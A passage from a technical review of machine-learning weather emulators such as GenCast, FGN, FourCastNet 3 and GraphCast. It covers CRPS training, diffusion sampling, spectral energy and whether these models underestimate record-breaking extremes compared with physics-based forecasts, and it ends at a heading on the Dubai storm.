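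A fixed forecast of 5 mm misses by 5 whatever happens and gets no credit, so it scores 5. The correct distribution also misses by 5 on average, since each sample is either exactly right or wrong by 10. But two of its samples differ by 10 half of the time, which gives a credit of 2.5 and a score of 2.5. An overconfident emulator that forecasts 10 mm on 80% of its runs scores 3.4. The expected score is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the real ones.

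The credit is what prevents smoothing. Without it, the CRPS is the mean absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

### How a diffusion model draws a sample

GenCast is a probabilistic emulator from Google DeepMind. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and does not train on the CRPS. In training, random noise of varying strength corrupts the target, and the network learns to recover the original from the corrupted version and the two preceding weather states (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GenCast*, 2023).

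The training loss is squared error, the same loss that blurs GraphCast. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, explain why the result is still a sample. If $\tilde x$ is the noisy version of a field $x$ and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the network's best guess is

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde x]=\tilde x+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde x)$$

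where $p_\sigma$ is the probability distribution of noisy fields. The gradient points towards more probable fields. The guess is an average and may be blurry, but the emulator uses it only as a direction in which to move the noisy field a little. It then guesses again with less noise.

The rain example shows how the average turns into a decision. Suppose that the noisy value is 6 mm and the true value can only be 0 or 10:

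| Strength of the noise (mm) | Best guess of the true value (mm) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

With strong noise, a noisy value of 6 gives almost no information about whether the storm hits, so the guess is close to the average. With weak noise, 6 is very unlikely to have come from 0, so the guess is 10. Similarly, a noisy value of 4 leads to 0. The initial noise determines which outcome the forecast reaches.

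At each step of a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise, refines it repeatedly into a 12-hour change in the weather, and adds this to the current state. The new state is the input for the next step, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. Price and colleagues trained it only on single steps, so it also avoids the extra smoothing that roll-out training causes under squared error. The drawback is the amount of computation, which Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, put at 39 passes through the network per step, or 1,170 for a full forecast.

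Running a deterministic emulator many times does not work as well as sampling from a probabilistic one. Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast by starting it from slightly different states. This ensemble had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 27% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, while GenCast did better on 97.4%. For the highest value within a region, which matters more for extremes, the figures were 7.0% and 97.6%.

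### How to train on the CRPS

Emulators trained on the CRPS need only one pass per step. The developer runs the network at least twice from the same weather state, with different random numbers as an extra input. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$, the loss at one grid point is

$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

This version is called the fair CRPS because it gives the right score on average even for a small ensemble. The ordinary ensemble formula also compares each member with itself, which halves the credit for spread in a two-member ensemble and encourages too little spread.

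With the fair version, if $x_1$ is exactly right, the loss is zero whatever $x_2$ is, so the second member can be arbitrarily wrong without a penalty. AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS, therefore uses a mixture called the almost fair CRPS. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) uses 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which raises the loss from zero to 1.25 when one member is right and the other is off by 100. FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia and its partners, began training with the ordinary formula and 16 members, which loses only a sixteenth of the credit for spread, and later changed to the fair one.

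The emulators differ most in how they use random numbers. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FGN, which draws only 32 random numbers per ensemble member and time step. These numbers enter layers that rescale the signals inside the network, and the same 32 act at every location. FGN also combines four separately trained networks to represent uncertainty about the model itself. AIFS-CRPS uses different random numbers at each location, and FourCastNet 3 uses eight random patterns on the globe, ranging in scale from very large to small.

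FGN makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, about eight times faster than GenCast, even though each of its networks has about three times as many parameters. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9% of the combinations that Alet and colleagues tested, by 6.5% on average. The last stages of its training used roll-outs of up to two days. Training on roll-outs need not smooth the forecast when the loss is the CRPS, because the best forecast for day two is still a set of distinct outcomes.

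### Why a score for each point is not enough

*FourCastNet 3* explains why a CRPS calculated point by point does not constrain the spatial pattern. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every grid point leaves each point with the right set of values, so the average score does not change, but it destroys the spatial structure of every map.

If a second town lies next to the first, the storm either drops 10 mm on both towns or misses both. The table compares the correct ensemble with the smooth forecast and with a shuffled ensemble, in which the storm hits or misses each town independently.

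| Forecast | CRPS at each town | CRPS of the two-town total | CRPS of the difference between the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns or neither | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Each town separately | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Always 5 mm at both | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The scores at the towns rule out the smooth forecast but not either of the other two. To tell those apart, we can use the total and the difference, which are the simplest versions of a long wave and a short wave. The shuffled forecast puts energy into the short wave where the truth has none.

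FourCastNet 3 adds a term to its loss that calculates the CRPS of each wave on the globe, at all wavenumbers. NeuralGCM has a similar term, but it filters out the high wavenumbers. The spectral term alone would also miss some unrealistic ensembles, because shuffling the members separately for each wave would leave it unchanged, even though the crests would no longer line up to form a storm. An unrealistic ensemble is much less likely to score well on both the pointwise and spectral terms, though even a good score on both doesn't guarantee that an ensemble is correct.

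FGN has no spectral term and still produces coherent maps. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because it has so few random inputs. All 87 million output values of a step depend on the same 32 numbers, so the network cannot easily vary the forecast for one town independently of its neighbour's. The easiest way to get every point right may be to learn how the points vary together. The team tested this by averaging the forecasts over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across before calculating the CRPS. Scoring averages penalises shuffling, just as scoring the two-town total does. FGN scored 8.7% better than GenCast on these averages and 7.5% better on regional maxima.

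Some of this structure extends across variables. Chalumeau and colleagues examined whether the strongest winds in tropical cyclone forecasts went with the lowest pressures. The rank correlation was -0.83 for FGN, whose loss does not compare wind with pressure, and -0.84 for GenCast, against -0.88 in the analyses used to initialize HRES.

### Do the spectra stay realistic?

FourCastNet 3 largely avoids the smoothing. After 15 days, the energy of a single ensemble member is within about 20% of ERA5's at every wavenumber, and the spectra are still accurate after 60 days, or 240 steps. *FourCastNet 3* also shows spectra for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which blur progressively with lead time, even though NeuralGCM was trained on a CRPS loss. NeuralGCM's filtered spectral term may be part of the reason, but its grid is also coarser. *FourCastNet 3* credits its model's spectra to the architecture as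 well as the loss, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Chalumeau and colleagues independently checked the spectra of global sea-level pressure and 10 m wind in forecasts for 178 tropical cyclones. FourCastNet 3 follows ERA5's spectrum at all scales and lead times, and GenCast has slightly less small-scale energy than ERA5. A later version of GenCast, fine-tuned on the HRES analyses, has a spectrum close to that of those analyses, with slightly less energy for wind. FGN has too much small-scale energy in both fields, and the excess for pressure grows with lead time.

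The evidence on GenCast is somewhat inconsistent. Price and colleagues found that its samples closely match ERA5 one day and 15 days ahead, while the average of 50 samples is blurred like GraphCast. But *FourCastNet 3* lists GenCast among the emulators that build up energy at high wavenumbers. That claim is based on the 500 hPa height in a case study of Storm Dennis. This field has so little energy at small scales that a trace of noise makes a large relative excess, so the choice of field may explain the disagreement.

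Alet and colleagues found no loss of fine detail in FGN's temperature or humidity forecasts out to 15 days. However, the spectrum of its 500 hPa height forecasts has a spike near a wavelength of 100 km, the spacing of the network's internal mesh. The spike is orders of magnitude smaller than the main signal.

Sampling also helps at much finer scales. The deterministic versions of the regional emulator *HRRRCast* blurred storm radar echoes within six hours, but its diffusion version stays sharp over the same period and closely matches the spectrum of its training data. The gain is mostly in the radar echoes, since the spectra of the other variables hardly differ between versions. Together with the three probabilistic emulators that kept their fine detail in the comparison by Garg and colleagues, these results make it very likely that sampling removes most of the small-scale deficit.

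### Too much detail

Many probabilistic emulators have too much energy at small scales rather than too little. In AIFS-CRPS, this excess spread to larger scales as the forecast went on, until contour lines on the maps became wiggly. The network predicts a change and adds it to a reference field, the current weather, so any noise in that field passes straight into the next state. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a remedy called reference field truncation, which stops the build-up by removing the finest scales from the reference field before adding the change. FourCastNet 3 instead predicts the next state directly, which its developers found more stable in long roll-outs.

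Such noise can be an early sign of failure. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) measured the energy at wavelengths below 400 km and recorded when it stayed above the highest level in ERA5 for more than 30 days. In unstable emulators, the excess tended to come before larger-scale errors, while in stable ones it stayed at the small scales and did little harm. GraphCast was among the unstable emulators, so an emulator that blurs its ten-day forecasts can still become noisy in a much longer run.

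*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) finds that NeuralGCM's ensemble has noise from the start. At the first step, the kinetic energy of the differences between ensemble members is spread almost evenly across wavenumbers above 100, as in white noise. This energy then falls for a few hours, whereas real differences between weather states should grow. The noise probably comes from the random input that the network adds as it encodes the starting state.

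FGN's excess is more regular. Its maps of upper-atmosphere humidity contain faint honeycomb patterns that match its internal mesh, as FastNet's do. Alet and colleagues suspect that FGN's 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would make neighbouring points vary together when they should not. They also found from average spectra that one of their trained networks produced unstable forecasts, and trained a replacement.

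Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, trained a diffusion model to generate daily maps of rain, temperature, humidity and wind for a given level of global warming. The model occasionally produces more rain than any event in its training data. A warmer climate should bring some larger events, but these were excessive. Bouabid and colleagues explain that diffusion models are unreliable where training examples are scarce, and that nothing in the model limits how large its output can be.

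The same emulator produces speckle, meaning random differences between neighbouring grid cells that the climate model does not have. The speckle can raise or lower extreme rainfall in a single land cell by up to 10%. Pooling the rain over larger areas of Nigeria brought its distribution closer to the climate model's, so regional estimates are more trustworthy than those for one cell. The speckle was present before the fine-tuning, which suggests that the generative model causes it.

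### Do diffusion models have a spectral bias of their own?

Diffusion models produce large features before small ones when generating a sample. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) tracks how much of each frequency an image generator has determined at each stage, and shows that the broad layout comes early and fine detail is complete only at the very end. The paper calls this spectral bias, but in this report the term refers to an effect that occurs during training.

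*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the usual explanation for why diffusion models generate large scales before small ones. Low frequencies have more variance, so noise hides them last and they reappear first. The atmosphere is an extreme case. For wind with the spectrum measured by aircraft, white noise has to be about 700 times weaker before a wave at wavenumber 200 stands out as clearly as one at wavenumber 5. The gap should be smaller for GenCast, which generates the 12-hour change in the weather, because long waves make up less of that change. Generating large scales first need not lose any detail if the network is accurate at the low noise levels where the small scales form.

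Drawing samples removes the incentive to smooth, but spectral bias in the strict sense can still keep a network from learning the small scales. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) studies flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the path from noise to data. With the standard loss, the generated images had too much energy at low frequencies and too little at high ones. In a simpler test, a small network had to generate images made of one slow and one fast wave. It learned the slow wave quickly, but the fast one was still missing at the end of training.

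Neither experiment used weather data. Spectral bias could explain GenCast's slight shortage of energy, but so could other imperfections, and Atlas, another diffusion model, has an excess. If the bias affects weather diffusion models, its effect on the spectrum is much smaller than that of squared error.

### Sharp forecasts with weak cyclones

In principle, sampling eliminates one cause of weak winds, averaging over possible wind directions, because each sample has a single direction. Price and colleagues found almost no bias in GenCast's wind speeds but a large negative bias in GraphCast's.

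Chalumeau and colleagues compared the highest 10 m wind near each tropical cyclone with the reference data. The ERA5-trained GenCast underestimated these winds at short and intermediate lead times, even though its CRPS around the cyclones was better than FourCastNet 3's. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average bias for about the first six days. Among the emulators fine-tuned on the HRES analyses, both FGN and GenCast underestimated the peaks.

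FGN's result is the most informative because its maps have too much small-scale energy, yet its cyclones are still too weak. Ordinary blurring therefore can't explain this weakness. The excess energy may lie far from any storm, where it doesn't raise the peak intensity.

Training data may contribute to the weak tropical cyclone winds in probabilistic emulators. ERA5 itself underestimates these winds, and the intensities in FGN and GenCast remain closer to ERA5's than to those in the HRES analyses, despite the fine-tuning. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest this may be a lingering effect of the first stage of training, but caution that the resemblance does not prove the cause. Both emulators were still closer to the HRES analyses than ERA5 was.

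## Do learned forecasts underestimate extremes more than physics-based ones?

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies that compare learned and physics-based models. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models mostly did better on the peak strength of storms. Results for heavy rain were mixed. Only a few of the studies examined record-breaking events, and physics-based models usually did better on those. The largest study of records has become the main evidence that learned models fail on unprecedented weather, but several groups have since disputed how to interpret its results.

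### A quarter of a million records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES. They defined records separately for each variable, grid cell and calendar month. A cell's July heat record, for example, is the highest temperature in its six-hourly ERA5 data for any July from 1979 to 2017. Cold records use the lowest temperature and wind records the highest wind speed. Any later value beyond these limits counts as record-breaking.

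Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on ERA5 up to 2017, so these records lie outside the range of their training data for that place and month, but the version of GraphCast that forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These figures count grid cells and times, so a single large heatwave adds many records, and the number of independent events is much smaller.

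| Test on 2020 | All values over land | Records only |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature error | GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES at most lead times, Pangu-Weather did not | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times, for heat and for cold |
| Wind error | All three beat HRES at nearly all lead times | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |
| Bias | Small for every model | Emulators too mild, HRES much less so |
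| Number of records forecast | – | Too few from the emulators, about right from HRES |

HRES's advantage on records was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018 and when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell.

The emulators' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the previous record. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues compare the emulators' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation that physical equations do not share.

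The main test judged the emulators against ERA5 but HRES against its own analyses. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated it with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, judging every model against the HRES analyses, and HRES again outperformed the others. But these analyses contained 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5, probably because their finer grid lets winds exceed a limit taken from ERA5 more easily. Many of these records may therefore reflect a difference between the two datasets rather than unprecedented weather.

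### What a perfect forecast would do on this test

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like this one mix two kinds of forecast. An emulator trained on squared error estimates the conditional mean, which is an average over many possible courses of the weather, so even a flawless emulator forecasts milder conditions than the most extreme of them. HRES is a single physical run that follows one possible course, so it can hit a record, overshoot it or miss it.

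A Gaussian example makes it possible to check this argument. Let the true temperature anomaly follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a perfect conditional-mean forecast have a correlation of 0.9 with it. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.9, and on days when the truth is $y$ it averages

$$0.9^2\,y=0.81\,y$$

The average forecast for a 4-sigma event, one four standard deviations above normal, is 3.24 sigma. The shortfall grows linearly with the size of the event, from 0.57 sigma for a 3-sigma event to 0.76 for a 4-sigma event and 0.95 for a 5-sigma event. The forecast exceeds 3 sigma about a third as often as the truth does. Events of this size are relevant to the study because a monthly record over 39 years is the largest of about 4,700 six-hourly values, and would be near 3.5 sigma if those values were independent and Gaussian.

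Emulators could therefore forecast too few records, and underestimate the largest ones most, even if they had no trouble extrapolating. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ideal conditional-mean forecasts. The effect comes from selecting days by their outcome, because on most days that turn out extreme, the unpredictable part of the weather also pushed the temperature up. If we instead select the days on which the forecast is 3.24, the true value averages exactly 3.24.

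The slope of the shortfall is more informative than the fact that it grows. A forecast with a hard cap would miss all of each additional degree, a slope of 1, whereas the conditional mean in this example misses only 0.19 of each. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their slopes with the slope a perfect conditional mean would produce.

The same example shows that the reply is incomplete. A random member of a perfect ensemble has realistic variability and forecasts 3-sigma events as often as they occur, but often on the wrong days. Its unpredictable part is independent of the real one, so it also averages 3.24 on a 4-sigma day, and its error is larger than the conditional mean's.

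| Forecast | Correlation with truth | Typical error, all days | Error on a 3-sigma event | Error on a 4-sigma event | Error on a 5-sigma event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect conditional mean | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Random member of a perfect ensemble | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Single run closer to the truth | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The last row describes a run with realistic variability that is somewhat more accurate than a random member. HRES may be such a run, because it starts from the best estimate of the current weather, while ensemble members start from deliberately altered versions of that estimate. The run does worse than the conditional mean over all days, equally well on 3-sigma events and better on larger ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal, and here it occurs even though the conditional mean contains more information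 about the weather.

So being a single physical run is not enough to explain HRES's lower error on records. HRES must also be closer to the truth than a random ensemble member, or the emulators must fall short of a perfect conditional mean. A further test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the emulators do fall short. To avoid selecting days by their outcome, they compared the operational GraphCast with HRES only on cases where both forecast a record, and HRES still had the smaller error. A perfect conditional mean with the same information would not have the larger error here, because it has the smallest squared error on any set of cases chosen from the forecasts alone. HRES's finer grid, information in its starting state that GraphCast's coarser input lacks, or a bias in GraphCast could each account for the result. The test also used HRES analyses as the truth, and these may share errors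 with HRES forecasts, especially in the first days.

Wessel and colleagues' results also suggest that HRES is not a typical ensemble member. For heat records in 2022, the HRES forecast was above the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, whereas a random member of a perfect ensemble would be above the mean in only half. They attribute HRES's lower error to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, but the Gaussian example shows that this alone would make the error larger. A cold bias in the ensemble is a more likely explanation, since observations were above all its members far more often than below all of them.

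### Scoring the information in a forecast

If we scored only the days on which records fell, a forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. One solution is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which replaces every value below the record with the record itself, in both the forecast and the observation, before calculating the ordinary CRPS. A day without a record then adds to the error only if the forecast gave some probability to a record, so the score penalises false alarms as well as misses.

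*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), by Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, proposes converting single-valued forecasts into probability distributions, which can then be scored. For each place, variable and lead time, a statistical procedure estimates these distributions from the outcomes that followed forecasts of each size, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. In the Gaussian example, a conditional-mean forecast of 2.7 is below the 3-sigma line, but the truth will exceed that line about one time in four. The procedure recovers this probability, and applying it to both HRES and the emulators removes the penalty for a muted forecast.

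Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, combined the procedure with the threshold-weighted CRPS. They verified every model's 2020 forecasts against ERA5 on a 1.5° grid. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable (including rain), type of record and lead time they considered. The models ranked almost the same on records as on ordinary weather. Verification against ECMWF's own analyses gave broadly similar results.

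These scores measure how much information a forecast contains, not how well a user could forecast a record with it. Biegert and colleagues fitted the procedure to the same year that they scored. If they had fitted it to earlier years, it would have given every new record a probability of zero, because it can assign probability only to values that have already occurred. For less extreme events, they also fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020. The ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES at the 99th percentile stayed largely the same.

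They also describe a parallel study of records in 2022 that is closer to the original test. It started HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora from the same analyses and verified them against those analyses. HRES scored best on the observed records alone. With the post-processed score, HRES was still best at short lead times but not consistently better at longer ones. The emulators mainly missed records, while HRES mainly raised false alarms. Most of the difference in rankings came from how strongly the models forecast extremes, not from how well they distinguished record days from other days.

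HRES therefore seems to have a real advantage on record-breaking events in the first few days, when its starting state and finer grid matter most. At longer lead times, much of its apparent advantage comes from how the forecasts are scored.

### Ensembles against ensembles

Comparing ensembles with each other avoids comparing an average with a single run. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from the operational versions of FGN (called WeatherNext 2) and GenCast with those from ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They used the ECMWF ensemble both raw and after a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. All the forecasts started from ECMWF analyses, and the study used HRES analyses as the truth.

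| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |
| Operational GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The improvements are relative to the raw physics-based ensemble.

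The first column is the most striking but the hardest to interpret, because its days were again selected by their outcome. Even a perfect ensemble misses many records. In the Gaussian example, all 50 of its members are too low for about 18% of 3-sigma events and 31% of 4-sigma events. A miss rate of 9–17% is therefore compatible with a good ensemble. The raw physics-based ensemble's much higher rate matters mainly because the other ensembles were tested on the same events.

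The second column avoids this problem because it includes forecast probabilities from all days. Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the raw ensemble predicted, whereas both emulators predicted them at close to the correct frequency. The statistical correction fixed most of the misses but made the ensemble predict too many records.

During the heatwave of 19 July 2022, the observed temperature in London was above every member of the physics-based ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours before the peak, but both emulators, especially GenCast, gave values near it a substantial probability.

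The dataset used as truth strongly affects such comparisons. In 2022 ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking cases by this definition and the HRES analyses had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the emulators had worse Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for records three days ahead but better ones at three and a half days. GenCast's earlier version, which had trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite dependence in a test on 2020, beating the physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the truth but doing worst of all the models when the HRES analyses were.

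At 5,778 weather stations, the emulators improved the Brier score for records by 7–10% three days ahead and by 16–19% three and a half days ahead. However, 50–52% of station records were above every member of the emulators' ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. All the ensembles miss far more records at stations than on the grid, probably because a grid cell about 28 km wide cannot represent the conditions at a single point.

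Wessel and colleagues tested one year and one variable, temperature near the ground, which varies smoothly in space. Their result may therefore not extend to cyclones or heavy rain. ECMWF has also refined the grid of its ensemble since 2022. Finally, the test may not always measure extrapolation. Records were defined relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so it may have seen equally extreme values for the same place and month.

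Van Velthoven and colleagues used records from 1979 to 2021, which removes this last problem. They compared four probabilistic emulators with ECMWF's ensemble on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, and measured how far each event exceeded the old record. Measured against ERA5, the emulators scored better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

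For heat, the emulators' advantage grew with the margin by which a record was broken, partly because the physics-based ensemble forecast very large records too often. This seems to conflict with Wessel and colleagues, who found that the ensemble forecast records too rarely. But the two groups used different verification data, grids and definitions of a record, and a model can forecast too few ordinary records and too many very large ones.

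Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic emulators to have similar trouble because these models train on the same historical data. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that the team is now testing them. For temperature in 2022, the evidence is against that expectation, though that evidence is weaker for wind.

### Cyclones and storms

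Emulators more clearly trail physics-based models on the strength of storms. In work that Messori and colleagues reviewed, FuXi and a diffusion-enhanced version of it predicted tropical cyclone intensity less accurately than HRES when measured against best-track data, which are retrospective estimates from all available observations. Measuring against ERA5 instead can reverse such a ranking. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three emulators matched the American physics-based model GFS on the storm's track but, unlike GFS, underestimated its low-level winds. For Typhoon Bebinca, an emulator predicted the track better than a regional physics-based model, but not the intensity.

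Studies of famous storms have the same selection effect as studies of records, since even a typical run from a perfect ensemble would be too weak on average for such storms. Selection cannot explain everything, though, because the physics-based models were tested on the same storms. Cyclone cores are small, so physics-based models plausibly benefit from their finer grids. ERA5's weak cyclones also limit what emulators can learn. GraphCast's intensities matched those of the HRES analyses after Subich and colleagues trained it further with their AMSE loss, so part of the gap for deterministic emulators comes from the squared-error loss.

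Physics-based models also make mistakes. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimated strong low-level winds, while ECMWF's model overestimated them. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the plains east of the Rocky Mountains by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, emulators predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the emulators did not reproduce the sharp temperature contrast, as we would expect if they smooth abrupt changes.

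Some of the best results come from combining the two types of model. Researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a fine-grid physics-based model to forecast the July 2023 floods in northern China. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecast came from GFS. Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain, so its winds, temperatures and humidity must have contained information about the extreme that the fine-grid model could turn into rain.

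### Monsoon rain

*GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast's rain with satellite estimates for the 2021 to 2024 monsoon seasons. GraphCast's regional average was only 0.15 to 0.36 mm per day too low. The heaviest 5% of daily totals began at 29.4 mm in the satellite data but at 19.6 to 20.0 mm in GraphCast, about a third lower. Days with close to 100 mm contributed noticeably to the season's rain in the satellite data but almost nothing in GraphCast.

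Luitel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to smoothing from minimising expected error. But the 95th percentile was nearly the same one, two and three days ahead, whereas smoothing due to uncertainty should increase with lead time. Much of the shortfall may come from other sources. GraphCast learned rainfall from ERA5, which may itself have too little heavy rain, and the satellite product started from a finer grid. Smoothing is a better explanation along the Western Ghats, the mountains of India's west coast, where GraphCast's peak rainfall was 15–20% too low after one day and 25–30% after three.

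Their study has no physics-based forecast for comparison. In a study from Bangladesh that Messori and colleagues reviewed, GraphCast had the lowest error for rain one to three days ahead, but ECMWF's model and GFS were better at detecting extreme rain. For the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than HRES but underestimated the total by more. Another group refined FuXi's rain forecasts to a 1 km grid over China and beat HRES, although every model, including HRES, underestimated the heaviest rain.

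### Heat two weeks ahead

Smoothing should be most severe when the weather is hardest to predict. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six deterministic emulators and three physics-based systems on forecasts of six heat events between 2021 and 2024, made 10 to 15 days ahead. They defined extremes as temperatures at least two standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average.

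FuXi had the lowest error over all land, 8% below that of a forecast of average conditions for the date, but it caught fewer than 10% of heat extremes at most lead times. Its maps lost fine detail abruptly between days 10 and 11, when it switches to a network trained for longer lead times. ECMWF's physics-based model caught more extremes than any emulator. Among the emulators, AIFS caught the most, with 17.7% at day 10 and 11.2% at day 15.

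The share of extremes caught also tends to be higher for models that forecast extreme heat too often. The American system caught the largest share, 37% over all land at day 10, but it forecast about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. ECMWF's model forecast 15–20% too little, and AIFS about 35% too little. AIFS was much closer to ECMWF's model on a score that also counts false alarms, and it had the lowest temperature error of any system within the heat events.

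The Gaussian example suggests that AIFS is sharper at this range than a conditional mean. With a correlation of 0.6, a perfect conditional mean would forecast only about 2% as many 2-sigma events as occur, whereas AIFS forecast 65% of the extreme area. This is probably because its developers did not train it for such long lead times, so its training rewarded less smoothing than the weather's uncertainty would justify. Climate warming since the reference period also makes the threshold easier to exceed. FuXi is closer to the conditional mean and correspondingly worse at warning of heat.

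### Temperature extremes in long climate runs

Comparisons using climate emulators avoid this selection effect because a run over many decades has to reproduce how often extremes occur, not the day each one happens. Gan Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, ran three versions of ACE2 from 1880 to 2020 with observed sea-surface temperatures. One was trained on ERA5 and the other two on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model.

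Over land in 1990–2019, ACE2-ERA5 was within 4% of ERA5 for both hot and cold extremes, defined as the hottest 1% of summer days and the coldest 1% of winter days relative to normal for the date. SHiELD's hot extremes were 13% too large and its cold extremes 18% too small. The deterministic emulator trained on SHiELD had similar errors of 9% and 17%. In 2001–2010, which neither deterministic emulator was trained on, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, depending on the threshold. The emulator trained on SHiELD had a similar excess, while ACE2-ERA5 generally matched ERA5.

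These emulators reproduced the temperature extremes in their training data, including the errors of a physics-based model. The extremes are 1% events, which happen about once per season and are milder than records, and temperature is the field that smoothing affects least. ACE2-ERA5 reproduces them even though it loses most of its small-scale rain variance. Relative to the normal variability of each place and month, its summer temperatures included a larger share of rare, large departures than ERA5's, whereas smoothing would reduce that share.

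## Are extremes underestimated because forecasts are smooth or because extremes are rare?

An emulator can reproduce ordinary hot days and still underestimate a record downpour or a Category 5 hurricane. Such storms are small, so a blurred forecast loses much of their peak. They are also rare, so the network had few or no examples to learn from. Either cause makes the forecast too weak, and the two are hard to separate because the most violent weather is usually both small and rare.

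Statisticians call the scarcity problem data imbalance. Suppose that one grid value in 10,000 belongs to an extreme, and that the network's error is 10 units there and 1 unit everywhere else. The extreme then accounts for about 1% of the total squared error. Removing its error would lower the loss about as much as cutting every ordinary error by half a percent, so the extreme has little influence on training.

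If the training data contain no event as strong as the one to forecast, the network has to extrapolate. Climate scientists call a physically possible event that is missing from the record a gray swan. Emulators also learn from decades that were cooler on average than today, which could make their forecasts of heat too mild even when equally extreme heat has occurred before.

| Cause | Extremes that suffer most | Change with lead time | What should help |
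|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Small ones, such as storm cores and heavy rain | Worsens as the weather becomes less predictable | Sampling, or a loss that preserves amplitude |
| Data imbalance | Rare ones of any size | Present from the first step | More examples, or more weight on them |
| Failure to extrapolate | Those stronger than anything in the training data | Present from the first step, with a limit near the training maximum | New, stronger examples |
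| Colder training climate | Heat above all | Present from the first step | Recent or warmer training data |

Smoothing here includes both the averaging that squared error rewards and any detail the network failed to learn, whose shares are in dispute.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

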